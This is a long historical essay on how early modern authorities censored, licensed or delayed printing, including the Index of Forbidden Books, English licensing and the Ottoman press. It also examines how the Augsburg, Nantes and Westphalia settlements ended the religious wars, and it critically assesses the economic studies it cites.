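Whether a new medium contributes to violence probably depends on what it carries and who decides that, as well as on how many people it reaches. Reach alone would not explain why German radio had a different effect in 1933 than in 1930, or why RTLM had a different effect from Radio Rwanda. But reach still matters. Rwanda had dozens of newspapers in 1994, but they had a limited readership in the countryside, where literacy was relatively low, and radio was most people's only source of news.

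Official backing made the content more dangerous. RTLM's threats were credible because militias and soldiers were killing Hutu who opposed the genocide, and its promise that killers would go unpunished was credible because the new government backed it. The *Malleus* depended on judges to act on it. At Innsbruck a single senior official had been able to stop Kramer, but by the late 1620s the prince-bishops of Würzburg and Bamberg were running large hunts themselves.

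The effect of official backing is hard to separate from the effect of content, because RTLM was both the most extreme station and the voice of the new regime. Radio Rwanda belonged to the government but had no detectable effect on the killing, which suggests that official ownership was not enough without the extreme message. Neither radio study covers an extreme message without official support, the case that would matter most for a technology anyone can use. The peasants of 1525 fought with a printed program and no ruler behind them, so violence can spread that way, but they were rebelling against the authorities. People who want to persecute a minority usually need the authorities to join in, or at least not to intervene.

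## Attempts to censor, license or delay the press

Rulers and churches also tried to hold printing back. Catholic authorities banned authors by name, English governments required printers to get permission before publishing, and the Ottoman sultans, according to a much-repeated story, stopped their Muslim subjects from printing for almost three centuries. The idea that censorship rarely works, a topic of Palmer's podcast, is hard to reconcile with Dewar's claim that control held countries back, because a ban does a country little harm if everyone ignores it.

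### Lists of forbidden books

In the first decades of printing, the church condemned particular books as it came across them. In 1521 Charles V forbade his subjects to read or own Luther's works, but printers in many cities kept selling them. From the 1540s Catholic authorities worked more systematically, publishing lists of banned books that historians call the Index of Forbidden Books. Theologians at the University of Paris issued the first formal list in 1544, and Louvain, Venice and the Spanish Inquisition followed within seven years. Pope Paul IV's list of 1559 condemned about a thousand writings. More than half contained nothing against religion and were banned only because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers protested, and in 1564 the church replaced the list with one that was more widely accepted.

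Enforcement depended on local officials. In Venice, government inspectors searched the customs house, shops and storehouses for forbidden books, burned them and fined their owners. Readers risked excommunication and the loss of their property. The church had the philosopher Giordano Bruno burned at the stake in 1600, but many banned authors came to no harm. The poet John Barclay, whose satires of Jesuit schools put him on the Index in 1608, moved to Rome eight years later at the pope's invitation. The papacy regarded the Index as binding on all Catholics, but France and most of Germany refused to accept it, and Spain used its own.

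Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, tested whether the lists worked. They matched the names of 2,118 banned authors to a catalog of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. They then compared banned authors with unbanned ones in the same cities and decades, because most authors go out of fashion even without a ban. For example, if the chance of appearing in print after a ban fell by 2 percentage points for banned authors and by half a point for everyone else, the effect of the ban would be a fall of 1.5 points. The comparison is fair if both groups were following the same trend before the ban, as they were for nearly all the lists.

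Before the Paris list of banned authors came out in 1544, an author who would be on it had a 2.3% chance per decade of being printed in any given city within 500 kilometers of Paris. Over the next thirty years, the ban lowered that chance by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds. The number of editions seems to have fallen by even more, but that estimate is much less certain.

The table shows the results for six lists in percentage points. The first column of figures is the average for all cities within 500 kilometers, including foreign ones, so the fall inside Venetian territory can be larger than this starting figure.

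| List | Chance of being printed before the ban | Change inside the jurisdiction | Change outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.3 | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6 | −2.5 | −1.0 (borderline) |
| Venice, 1549 | 1.9 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| Rome, 1559 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 (could be chance) |
| Parma, 1580 | 1.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Munich, 1582 | 1.3 | −1.2 | −0.2 (could be chance) |

Becker and colleagues conclude that the lists were effective only in the jurisdictions that issued them, but their figures show that the Paris and Venice lists also reduced printing abroad, though by less. If foreign printers had simply taken over the banned titles, the last column would show increases. That column may omit some secret printing, since printers of illegal books often put a false city on the title page. Becker and colleagues also count an author as banned if a list named even one of his works.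 Aristotle and Cicero qualified because Protestants had written prefaces to editions of their books. Including such authors probably makes the bans look weaker than they were.

The lists came too late to undo the Reformation. In the Protestant cities of the Empire, authors who were later put on an Index accounted for about 60% of editions around 1517, and their share stayed fairly steady until 1550. In Catholic cities their share peaked around 1550 and then dropped sharply. The lists of Rome and Parma reduced the printing of dissenting Catholics but had no measurable effect on the printing of Protestants, whom printers near Rome had hardly published before.

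Becker and colleagues also looked for economic damage, but their evidence for it is weaker. They report that cities that increased the share of banned authors in their output after 1550 had grown more by 1600, by 7.5% for a typical difference (one standard deviation). After adjustments for universities, waterways and a few other advantages, this result could be due to chance. The adjustments leave out religion and region, although the Protestant ports of the north were growing quickly for reasons that had little to do with books. The paper's formula also subtracts the later share from the earlier one, apparently by misprint. Taken literally, it would mean that cities that reduced their share of banned authors grew faster. These results give little support to Dewar's claim that control held countries back.

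### What the Index cost Italian scholars

The case that censorship harmed scholarship is stronger. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, collected the names of scholars at Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750. They roughly measured each scholar's quality by counting the editions of his works, including later reprints, in modern library catalogs. The median fell from 93 editions for Italian scholars of 1470–1539 to 27 for those of 1680–1749, while the British median rose from 77 to 137.

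To find out how much of the decline was due to the Index, they built a model in which each generation of scholars learns from the books of the previous one and then writes its own. Some books conform to Catholic teaching and others do not, and printers choose the kind that offers them more. Good unorthodox books therefore lead to better unorthodox books in the next generation, and also to more of them. The algebra reduces to a simple rule for the odds that an author is unorthodox:

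new odds = (1 − c) × (old odds)²

Here c is the share of unorthodox books that the church suppresses, which Blasutto and de la Croix estimate at 18%. A generation lasts seventy years.

Around 1500 the odds in the model were about 1.06, so about 52% of authors were unorthodox. The model squares the odds each generation, which raises them if they are above 1 and lowers them if they are below. Without censorship, the unorthodox share would have risen to 62% by 1680–1749. Censorship multiplied the squared odds by 0.82, so they fell to 0.82 × 1.06², or 0.92, in the next generation, and the share was down to 29% by the end of the period. Fairly light censorship could therefore have a large effect, because each generation had less unorthodox work to build on.

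Blasutto and de la Croix conclude that without censorship, the average log of publications per scholar in 1680–1749 would have been 43% higher. Other versions of the model give figures from 27% to 59%. Because the measure is logarithmic, the increase in publications themselves would have been much larger than 43%. The Italian average was 3.4, or about 30 editions. Raising it by 43% gives 4.88, or about 130 editions, slightly more than the British average of the time. By the same method, the fall in Italian incomes explains only about a quarter as much.

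Half of the loss comes from books that later scholars could not get, and half from talented people moving to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, was a capable mathematician in Rome who gave up mathematics for church law and became an authority on it.

The size of the estimate depends heavily on the share of authors who are unorthodox at the start of the model. At a censorship rate of 18%, the tipping point is an unorthodox share of 55%. If the share around 1500 had been 56% instead of 52%, the same censorship would have failed in the model and unorthodox authors would have come to dominate. Nobody has counted unorthodox authors directly, so Blasutto and de la Croix infer their number from the much smaller group whom the church censored, between 5% and 11% of scholars. Modern library catalogs also favor authors who became famous later. It is reasonable to believe that the Index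 was an important cause of Italy's decline, since the timing fits and the mechanism is plausible, but the 43% figure is no more reliable than the model that produced it.

### Licensing in England

An Index usually bans books that have already been printed. The English system was meant to stop books before they were printed, and the Crown left much of the work to the book trade. In 1557 Mary I chartered the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, bookbinders and booksellers. From then on almost nobody outside the company could lawfully print. Its officers could search shops and seize illegal books and presses. In 1586 a royal decree confined printing to London, apart from one press each in Oxford and Cambridge. New books also needed approval from a licenser, often a chaplain to the archbishop of Canterbury or the bishop of London.

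The government spent little on the arrangement because the stationers had their own reasons to enforce it. A member who entered a title in the company's register gained the sole right to print it, so every illegal printer was also a competitor. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) mentions that the stationers sometimes used violence to protect their monopoly. Readers faced higher prices and a smaller choice of books as a result of the arrangement.

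Licensing broke down in 1641, when Parliament, then in conflict with Charles I, abolished the Star Chamber, the court that had punished illegal printers. Printers then produced pamphlets in great numbers. George Thomason, a London bookseller, collected more than 22,000 pamphlets, newspapers and books between 1640 and 1661. In June 1643, during the civil war, Parliament brought licensing back, with licensers it chose itself. The stationers had lobbied for the order.

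John Milton attacked licensing in *Areopagitica* (1644), which he published without a license. He had recently written in favor of divorce, and the stationers had complained about him to Parliament. He argued that people come to know the truth by testing it against error, so a government that protects them from bad books also keeps them ignorant. He also objected that licensers would need great learning and judgment, and that nobody like that would want to spend his days reading other people's manuscripts. Milton had met the elderly Galileo in Italy, where scholars told him that censorship had left their country with little new writing except flattery. They were only a few unhappy people, but they were describing the loss that Blasutto and de la Croix try to measure.

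Milton's idea of a free press had limits. He did not want to tolerate Catholic writings, and he accepted that the state could destroy a harmful book after it was published. In 1651 he served as licenser of a government newspaper. Parliament ignored *Areopagitica* and kept the licensing order in force.

After the monarchy returned, Parliament gave the licensing system a new legal basis with the Licensing Act of 1662. In 1664 the government executed John Twyn for printing a book that justified rebellion. The act was temporary, so Parliament had to keep renewing it. It lapsed from 1679 to 1685, during another political crisis, and in 1695 the House of Commons let it expire for good.

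The Commons dropped the act mainly for practical reasons. It officially objected to the stationers' monopoly, to the delays that importers suffered at the customs house, and to the act's failure to define an "offensive" book. The philosopher John Locke had also complained about the monopoly, which he said made English editions of the classics expensive and bad. He had written to a friend in Parliament that people should be free to print whatever they were free to say, and answer for it afterwards, but the Commons did not include this broader argument in its official reasons.

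At least three new London newspapers started in 1695, and printers soon set up in provincial towns. The government still prosecuted authors for seditious libel, and from 1712 it taxed newspapers. The stationers, who had lost their monopoly, lobbied for the copyright law of 1710. Becker and colleagues measured the effect of the Index, but no one has done the same for English licensing. The history of licensing suggests that it needed a strong government and a trade that profited from helping to enforce it, and by 1695 the Commons no longer thought its benefits justified the monopoly.

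### The Ottoman delay

Ottoman Turks wrote their language in Arabic letters, and nobody had official permission to print it in Istanbul until 1727. The first book followed in 1729, almost three centuries after Gutenberg began. Jewish refugees from Spain had printed a law book in Istanbul in 1493, so ignorance of the technique can't explain the delay. According to İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)*, Armenians opened a press there in 1567 and Greeks in 1627.

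Coşgel and colleagues attribute the delay to the ruler's need for legitimacy. Subjects who believe that a ruler has a right to govern are easier to tax, and in the Ottoman Empire religious scholars did much to spread that belief. Preachers gave the Friday sermon in the sultan's name. In the sixteenth century the chief jurist ruled that a tithe, in principle a tenth of the harvest, could lawfully be as high as half. The scholars owed their influence partly to their control of teaching. A student read a text aloud to his master, who decided whether he understood it well enough to pass it on. If anyone could learn from a cheap printed book, the scholars would lose influence, and their support would be less useful to the sultan.

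Suppose that printing would raise the wealth a ruler can tax from 100 to 120, but would lower the share he can collect from 20% to 15%. The country would be richer, but his revenue would fall from 20 to 18. A ruler who cares about revenue would block the press. Coşgel and colleagues write this more generally as

revenue = b × S × θ × e^(γθ)

S is the country's present surplus, and b is the basic share of it that the ruler collects. θ (theta) measures how productively people use the new technology and equals 1 when they do not use it at all. γ (gamma) is positive if the technology strengthens the ruler's legitimacy and negative if it weakens it. When γ is negative, revenue rises with θ only up to −1/γ and then falls. If γ is −0.5, the ruler will allow uses up to θ = 2 and forbid the rest. If γ is −1 or lower, he will ban the technology outright. If γ is positive or only slightly negative,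 he will leave the technology alone.

This explains some facts that general religious conservatism does not. The Ottomans adopted firearms within decades, and guns helped soldiers collect taxes. By 1450 European kings relied less on the church for their legitimacy, and a printer expelled by one king could move to another's territory. Coşgel and colleagues argue that by the 1720s the sultans too had found other supporters in the provincial notables, while a few families had taken over the top religious posts and lost the respect of ordinary believers.

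People usually cite two decrees to explain the delay. Sultan Bayezid II supposedly banned printing in Arabic letters in 1485, and his son Selim I is said to have renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. Coşgel and colleagues doubted the story because no one has produced the text of the decrees. They still thought some severe restriction must have existed, partly because the 1727 decree promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden".

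Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the story of a ban to its origin. According to a tribute by her former teacher, the Harvard historian Ann Blair (2023), Schwartz looked for four supposed bans and found evidence of only two decrees about printing, neither of them a ban. One was Murad III's order of 1588 telling his officials not to obstruct European merchants who sold Arabic books. The other was the permission of 1727. The earliest claim of a ban that she could find was in a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, a traveler who knew no Arabic and gave no evidence. A century later Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner, wrote that the Turks did not print but that no law prevented them. Historians still repeated Thevet's version, which suited Europeans who wanted to show that the East was backward and Ottoman reformers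 who blamed religion for holding the empire back.

Schwartz also objected to asking why the Ottomans did not print. In her abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) quotes, she argues that the question treats Europe's experience as the normal one. This is a fair warning, but since people in the same city were printing in Hebrew, it is still natural to ask why their Muslim neighbors did not.

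There are signs of religious reluctance to print. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, quotes a European report that the Turks would not print because they thought printed scriptures would no longer be scriptures. The fatwa, or legal opinion, that accompanied the 1727 permission excluded books on Islamic law, theology and the interpretation of the Qur'an, a restriction that lasted until 1802. This exclusion is the best surviving evidence for the model, because it protected exactly the subjects on which the scholars' authority rested. But it also protected copyists, who made their living from such books. İstanbul Tarihi cites a figure of 80,000 copyists in the eighteenth century.

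The scholars' behavior counts against the model. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that they were closely involved in printing from the start. The chief jurist issued the fatwa that made it lawful, and he appointed three judges to check the books for errors. After the first printer, İbrahim Müteferrika, died in the 1740s, two senior judges took over his press. A group that expected printing to ruin it would be unlikely to have done this, though Coşgel and colleagues might reply that the scholars had already lost most of what they had to protect.

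Customers were also scarce. Müteferrika printed 17 works in 12,500 copies between 1729 and 1742. His successors printed only one more, a second edition of a dictionary, before closing. An official who bought the equipment in the 1780s lost money on histories that did not sell. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* describes Müteferrika's venture as a chance event in a society that was not ready for it. If a ban had been keeping printed books from eager readers, the books should have sold well once it ended. Coşgel and colleagues can answer that people had never formed the habit of buying books because so few had been available. By their count, the industry produced 33 books in the whole eighteenth century and 278 in the decade after 1831, by which time the state was printing for its schools.

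So the model may explain why the authorities did not allow religious books to be printed for another seventy-five years after 1727. It explains the previous 277 years poorly, because there is no good evidence that the sultans were forbidding anything. No one can say how much harm the delay did without knowing how many books Ottoman readers would have bought.

### Which books the censors feared

Palmer, who wrote a history of how Renaissance readers treated Lucretius, has observed that censors tended to fear the wrong books. Lucretius was a Roman poet who taught that everything consists of atoms and that the gods take no interest in human affairs. In 1557 Michele Ghislieri, an inquisitor who later became pope, advised against banning Lucretius, arguing that people read such works as fables. In the next century the church did condemn atomism, and it censored Galileo partly because he supported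 the theory. The church was just as slow to condemn Copernicus's theory. Pope Clement VII heard about it in 1533 and liked it. Copernicus's book came out in 1543, and the church condemned it in 1616, after astronomers had been reading it for decades.

The censors did catch some important authors. Among scholars active in 1470–1539, the median censored author has more than a thousand editions in modern libraries, compared with 93 for all scholars. Fame probably attracted the censors' attention, and they had the advantage of judging most of these authors decades later. They were also right to see Luther as a danger to the church. But they could not tell in advance which harmless-looking book would matter in a hundred years, and by the time a censor could find out, it would be too late to suppress the book.

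Control of the press worked best when it targeted named authors who did not yet have followers in a territory, and when the ruler there wanted it. Spain came closest to meeting these conditions. Its Inquisition was already prosecuting heretics in the 1480s, and printers there never published more than one of the ten leading Protestant authors in any five-year period. Spain's list of banned books made almost no difference when it appeared in 1551, because there was little left to suppress. The median scholar active in Spain and Portugal in 1470–1539 has 47 editions, but the median for those active in 1680–1749 is only 6, a steeper fall than Italy's. Censorship was surely not the only reason, but such thorough suppression of heretics probably led to the loss of some astronomers too.

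## How the religious wars were brought to an end

Protestants in Germany and France had princes and armies on their side, so Catholic rulers could not suppress them as Spain's rulers had. The two sides eventually ended the religious wars by agreeing on who could worship where, who kept the church's land and who would judge disputes. The main settlements were the Peace of Augsburg in 1555, the Edict of Nantes in 1598 and the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

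### Augsburg, 1555

Charles V won his first war against the Lutheran princes, in 1546–47, but lost a second in 1552. He left his brother Ferdinand to negotiate. German History in Documents and Images provides the terms in translation as *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*. Catholic and Lutheran rulers promised not to fight one another over religion. Each ruler could choose either confession for his own lands, and none could try to convert another's subjects. Joachim Stephan, a law professor, summed this up in 1586 as "whose the regime, his the religion", according to the encyclopedia entry *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)*. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave with their families, after paying overdue taxes and a fee for release from serfdom.

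The negotiators froze the ownership of church land instead of deciding who deserved it. Protestant rulers kept the monasteries they had taken before the Treaty of Passau in 1552, and Ferdinand ordered the Empire's supreme court to reject lawsuits over them. The negotiators also postponed the question of doctrine. An excerpt in RETOPEA's *Augsburg 1555* shows that they expected agreement on faith to take a long time and feared more wars in the meantime. Officially the peace was to last until the churches reunited, but the parties agreed to keep it even if that never happened.

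The Peace of Augsburg protected only Catholics and Lutherans. This mattered little in 1555, when hardly any German prince was Reformed, but the elector Palatine converted a few years later and the elector of Brandenburg in 1613. Reformed princes argued that the peace covered them because they accepted a revised version of the Augsburg Confession, the Lutheran creed of 1530. Many Catholics and Lutherans disagreed.

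The bishoprics were a worse problem, because the two sides could not agree on what should happen when a bishop who ruled a territory became a Protestant. Ferdinand decreed, on the emperor's authority, that such a bishop must resign and that a Catholic must succeed him. The text records that the two sides had not agreed to this, so Protestants could argue that the decree did not bind them. In return, Ferdinand promised in a separate declaration that Lutheran knights and towns in the bishops' lands could keep their form of worship, but Catholics later disputed that promise.

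Emperor Ferdinand II exploited all these weaknesses in March 1629, when he was winning the Thirty Years' War. His Edict of Restitution ordered Protestants to give back the church lands they had taken since 1552. According to an account from CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, it also canceled Ferdinand I's declaration and limited the peace to Catholics and followers of the unrevised Augsburg Confession. Even Lutheran princes who had stayed loyal to him now stood to lose land. He suspended the edict to keep them from joining Sweden, but Saxony joined the Swedes in 1631.

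### Nantes, 1598

The French crown issued eight edicts of peace between 1562 and 1580, but the wars continued. Musée protestant's *Point de vue synoptique des huit édits précédant l'Edit de Nantes* (2014) calls the edicts' forceful commands mostly an admission of powerlessness. The edicts were still useful as drafts for the Edict of Nantes. By 1563 the crown had settled on allowing Protestant worship on nobles' estates, in towns where it already took place, and in some other places that the king would name.

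Henry IV, who had given up Protestantism to secure the throne, used the same formula in the Edict of Nantes in 1598. Under the edict, which Musée protestant's *Edit de Nantes* (2014) reproduces in French, Protestants could worship wherever they had done so publicly and repeatedly in 1596 or the first eight months of 1597. Each district got an additional site, usually in the suburbs of a town. Protestants could not worship publicly in Paris or within five leagues (about 20 kilometers) of it. They could hold any public office, but they still had to pay tithes to Catholic priests.

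Protestants did not trust Catholic judges to enforce these rights, so Henry created special courts. Those at Bordeaux and Grenoble each had two presidents and twelve councillors, split evenly between Catholics and Protestants. Equal numbers from each side had to hear a case unless the parties agreed otherwise. Paris got a weaker version, with one Protestant among seventeen judges.

The Protestants' other security was military. In 1570 the crown had let them keep four fortified towns. It granted eight in 1576 and about fifteen in 1577, according to *Une solution armée de coexistence*, a study of these strongholds. In 1598 they kept every place they had held the previous August. Musée protestant's *The Edict of Nantes (1598)* counts 150 places of refuge, 51 of them with garrisons. The king would pay up to 180,000 écus a year for the troops and a separate 45,000 écus for purposes he preferred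 not to specify, including the pastors' salaries.

But the strongholds had less legal protection than the courts. Henry granted them for only eight years, in a royal warrant separate from the edict. In the warrant, which appears in Henri IV's *Édit de Nantes*, the Protestants accept the king's word instead of asking for a more formal guarantee. The high courts had registered the edict and would have to register its repeal, but a king could withdraw a warrant whenever he liked, as History of War's *Edict of Nantes, 13 April 1598* points out.

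Henry and his son Louis XIII renewed the grant until 1620. By then the crown regarded the strongholds as a "State within the State", in the words of Musée protestant's *Protestant Strongholds*, and Louis captured them in wars that ended in 1629. He confirmed the Protestants' right to worship, but they now depended on royal goodwill. Louis XIV interpreted the edict more and more narrowly from 1660. In the 1680s he used dragoons to terrorize Protestants into converting, and in October 1685 he revoked the edict. He banished the pastors and forbade other Protestants to emigrate, which denied them even the right to leave that Augsburg had given dissenters 130 years earlier.

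### Westphalia, 1648

The Peace of Westphalia consisted of two treaties, one with Sweden at Osnabrück and one with France at Münster. The Osnabrück treaty, which German History in Documents and Images also translates, contains most of the rules on religion. Its main device was a reference date. Whoever had held church property on 1 January 1624 would keep it, and subjects who had worshipped in a certain way at any time that year could continue. Protestants had wanted 1618, before their defeats, and Catholics had wanted a later year, so 1624 was a compromise.

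With a reference date, a judge only needed to find out who had been using a building in 1624, not which church was true or who had started the trouble. The date also made conversion and conquest less rewarding. Under the Peace of Augsburg, a prince who changed confession could make his subjects change too, but when the elector of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to become king of Poland, Saxony stayed Lutheran.

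The negotiators also fixed the other faults of the 1555 settlement. They gave the Reformed the same rights as Lutherans, though they still banned every other confession. The rule that a bishop who converted must resign now applied to Protestant bishops too. Catholics and Protestants would share public offices equally in Augsburg and three other mixed cities.

In the diet, the two confessions would negotiate as separate blocs whenever they disagreed about religion, and neither could outvote the other. Suppose the diet had sixty Catholic votes and forty Protestant ones. Before 1648 the sixty could pass a law on church land by themselves, but now they needed the Protestant bloc's agreement. This rule protected both confessions, but it caused deadlock whenever the blocs could not agree. The negotiators could not agree on whether majorities should decide taxes, and left that question to the next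 diet.

The peace terms were less generous in the emperor's own lands. Protestant exiles from Austria and Bohemia could go home if they obeyed the local Catholic laws. Those whose estates the emperor had confiscated before they sided with Sweden or France did not get them back. The Bohemian nobles whose revolt had started the war were among those who gained least from the peace.

### A Lutheran family in a Catholic territory

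The table shows what a hypothetical Lutheran weaver's family in a small town under a Catholic prince could claim, first under the Augsburg rules and then under the Osnabrück treaty. The treaty made their rights depend on what had happened in the town in 1624.

| | Before 1648 | After 1648, no Lutheran worship in 1624 | After 1648, public Lutheran worship in 1624 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worship | Nothing the prince had to allow | Prayers at home, and public services in the neighborhood | Public services in their own town |
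| Schooling | No guarantee | Private teachers or Lutheran schools abroad | Any Lutheran school they had in 1624 |
| Guilds, inheritance, hospitals, burial | No guarantee | Same rights as Catholics | Same rights as Catholics |
| Leaving | Could sell up and go, and had to go if the prince insisted | The prince could still order them out, but they kept the right to sell their property or have relatives manage it | Could stay |

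A later article of the treaty provides for dissenting subjects whose lord orders them to emigrate. The full treaty gives them at least three years to leave, or five if they already dissented when the peace was published. The introduction to the translation therefore overstates the change when it describes the treaty as ending a prince's right to make dissenters choose between conforming and leaving.

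In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg expelled about 20,000 Lutherans and gave those without property eight days to leave. He called them rebels to deny them the three years normally allowed for emigration. The expulsion was cruel, but it did not start a war. Protestant princes objected at the imperial diet, and the king of Prussia took in most of the exiles.

### The myth of Westphalian sovereignty

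The text of the Osnabrück treaty contradicts the common view of the Peace of Westphalia as the origin of the modern system of sovereign states, in which each government has exclusive authority within its own borders. *Rethinking the Sovereign State Model*, by the political scientist Stephen Krasner, describes this view as the general understanding. The treaty left German princes with less power over their subjects' religion than they had in 1555, and it barred them from using force to pursue claims against other members of the Empire. If a dispute remained unsettled after three years, everyone who had joined the peace had to help the injured party. France and Sweden became guarantors of the settlement, which gave them a legal reason to concern themselves with the Empire's constitution, as the political science blog Duck of Minerva notes in *The Myth of Westphalia*.

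The princes' right to make alliances with foreign powers is weak support for the usual view, though defenders of that view often cite it. The treaty ruled out alliances against the emperor or the Empire, and Lutheran princes had already allied with France in 1552. The treaty's confirmation of Switzerland's exemption from the Empire's courts is a better argument, but it applied to one country and recognized a freedom the Swiss already had in practice.

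Andreas Osiander, in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (2001), argues that scholars of international relations have been judging the present against a largely imaginary past. Schmidt, in *To Order the Minds of Scholars* (2011), finds that scholars had long attached various meanings to the Peace of Westphalia, including the beginnings of collective security, and that "Westphalian system" came to stand for sovereignty, territory and nonintervention only from the late 1960s. The treaties had a more local importance, as they shaped the Holy Roman Empire's constitution until its end in 1806 (Library of Congress, *The Peace of Westphalia*, 2017).

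### Why the peace held

Exhaustion is a common explanation for the end of the wars, but it explains why the two sides signed a peace better than why the peace lasted. The death toll of the Thirty Years' War must have made compromise more attractive, though the talks still took five years and the armies fought throughout. The French were surely tired of war by their seventh edict, but it failed like the others. The Peace of Augsburg followed two short wars and still brought Germany a long peace. By 1720 hardly any German could remember the Thirty Years' War, yet the religious peace lasted for the rest of the century.

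Better rules are a more convincing explanation in the Empire, because the negotiators of 1648 corrected the provisions that had caused trouble since 1555. Princes still broke the rules, as at Salzburg, but the injured side now had a text to cite and a bloc in the diet to take up its case.

This explanation fits France poorly. History of War notes that the general articles of the Edict of Nantes were similar to those of the edicts of 1576 and 1577, neither of which had brought a lasting peace. The main change by 1598 was in the balance of power. Henry had defeated or bought off the leaders of the Catholic League, he was about to make peace with Spain, and the Protestants had their garrisons. Once the garrisons were gone and a hostile king was on the throne, the same articles no longer protected the Protestants. In the Empire, by contrast, neither confession was ever strong enough to do without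 the treaty, and both had powerful allies abroad.

In Cato Unbound's *The Trouble in Getting to Denmark* (2019), the economists Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama summarize their theory, which goes further back, to how rulers governed. Medieval states were too weak to tax and police everyone in the same way, so they relied on identity rules, which treat people differently according to their religion or rank. For example, rulers let Jews lend money at interest, which the church made difficult for Christians, and then taxed the profits. A ruler who raised money this way had little reason to build a proper tax system. Like the sultans in Coşgel and colleagues' model, he also relied on religious leaders for legitimacy, and in return enforced the church's doctrines.

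In Johnson and Koyama's account, the Reformation broke this partnership, and rulers spent more than a century failing to restore it. Meanwhile they built states that could collect taxes and enforce general rules, which are the same for everyone, and so they needed religion less. Johnson and Koyama explicitly reject the idea that the wars simply exhausted the religious disputes. *Toleration, Persecution, and State Capacity*, the first chapter of their book, describes how Emperor Joseph II gave Jews civic rights in 1782 but also limited the powers of their courts and later made them adopt family names. He wanted everyone under the same law, including those who did not want to be.

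This is a good account of how religious freedom arrived in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but it does not explain the peace of 1648. Louis XIV ran one of the strongest states in Europe and used its strength to revoke the Edict of Nantes. The Holy Roman Empire was a weak state, yet it kept its religious peace for a century and a half. Its treaty was made of identity rules, so a person's religious rights depended on his confession and on how people in his town had worshipped in 1624. Johnson and Koyama would call this conditional toleration, a permission that can be withdrawn, and they already put the uneasy peace before 1618 in that category.

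Their evidence on state strength is also hard to interpret. They observe that religious violence was worst in England and France, where the state was relatively strong, and that Poland, where it was weak, saw little persecution. They attribute this to the old partnership with the church breaking down first in the stronger states. But if state strength first increases persecution and later reduces it, the theory can fit almost any case unless someone specifies when the change should come.

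Hans Eicholz, replying in Cato Unbound's *Realizing Religious Liberty* (2019), gives more weight to competition among princes, churchmen, cities and states. That explanation fits the Empire better. A prince who drove out skilled subjects lost them to a rival, as when the king of Prussia welcomed the Salzburgers. However, competition did not stop Louis XIV from driving out weavers and watchmakers, even though his neighbors were eager to have them.

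### Could they have agreed in 1555?

If the rules of 1648 were better, could the Empire have adopted them at Augsburg in 1555, without the Thirty Years' War? The negotiators would not have had to invent very much, because they already knew the main techniques. They used 1552 as a reference date for church property, and they protected both confessions in mixed cities. Ferdinand's separate declaration even protected existing Lutheran worship in the bishops' lands, much as the 1624 rule later did throughout most of the Empire.

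Neither side would have accepted the rest of the 1648 settlement in 1555. Catholics had the majority in the diet and no reason to give it up. Lutheran princes were still converting their own territories, and a reference year for worship would have forced them to tolerate Catholics there. Both sides also still hoped to reunite the church on their own terms. Nobody was pressing hard for the Reformed, who had few princes to speak for them. By 1648 Catholics had failed to win with their majority, and Swedish and French armies were in Germany. A slightly better treaty in 1555 seems possible, especially one with an agreed rule about bishoprics, but the full settlement probably depended on a military stalemate that did not yet exist.

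### What the settlements did about printing

These agreements regulated the conflict and left the press mostly to existing laws. But the Edict of Nantes included an article on books, which appears in English in Macmillan's *A French King Establishes Limited Religious Toleration*. Protestants could print and publicly sell works about their religion only in places where they could worship publicly. In other towns, officials and theologians had to inspect books first, as earlier laws required. The Osnabrück treaty required magistrates to stop anyone from attacking the peace in sermons, lessons or writing.

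Both provisions restricted what people could publish, but neither limited the number of presses or was meant to slow the spread of printing. By 1648 Europe had had printing presses for two centuries, and the negotiators spent their time on land, offices and places of worship. Catholic and Protestant printers went on attacking each other's doctrines afterwards, but winning a dispute over doctrine no longer gave a prince a claim to his neighbor's monasteries.

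## How readers learned which printed matter to trust

The peace treaties settled who owned the monasteries, but they were not meant to help readers decide whether to believe a pamphlet, a map or a medical book. Harari thinks Europe needed two centuries to build institutions that could identify which printed works were reliable. His view assumes that the press by itself did little to separate reliable works from unreliable ones, and historians of the book disagree about whether that is true.

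### Eisenstein and Johns

Eisenstein (1968) made the classic case for the press in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*. Scribes repeated the mistakes in the books they copied and added their own, so a text got worse the more often it was copied. A printer produced several hundred nearly identical copies, which went to buyers in different towns. If a buyer found an error, the printer could correct it in the next edition, and later scholars could start from the better text. Eisenstein called this typographical fixity and thought that rapid progress in learning depended on it. Astronomers and mapmakers, for instance, first reprinted the work of the ancient Greeks and then surpassed it before 1600.

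Print also kept texts from disappearing. In 1417 the Italian scholar Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of Lucretius's poem. The manuscript has since been lost and a copy survived, but Eisenstein thinks the poem was safe only after a printer published it in 1473. Thirty more editions appeared by 1600. She did not claim that everything printers preserved was worth having. Early printed maps were less accurate than the handmade charts sailors used. Before 1500, printers also produced fifteen editions of writings that readers took for ancient Egyptian wisdom but that were compiled in the third century AD.

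Adrian Johns, a historian at the University of Chicago, thinks printing was not inherently reliable and people had to make it so over time, as Times Higher Education's *Printing practice done by the book* explains. In *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books*, Johns says early printers did not feel bound to follow an author's copy letter by letter, so an author who cared about the wording had to supervise the work in person. Piracy was also common. By about 1525, unauthorized printers were producing Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of his own printers.

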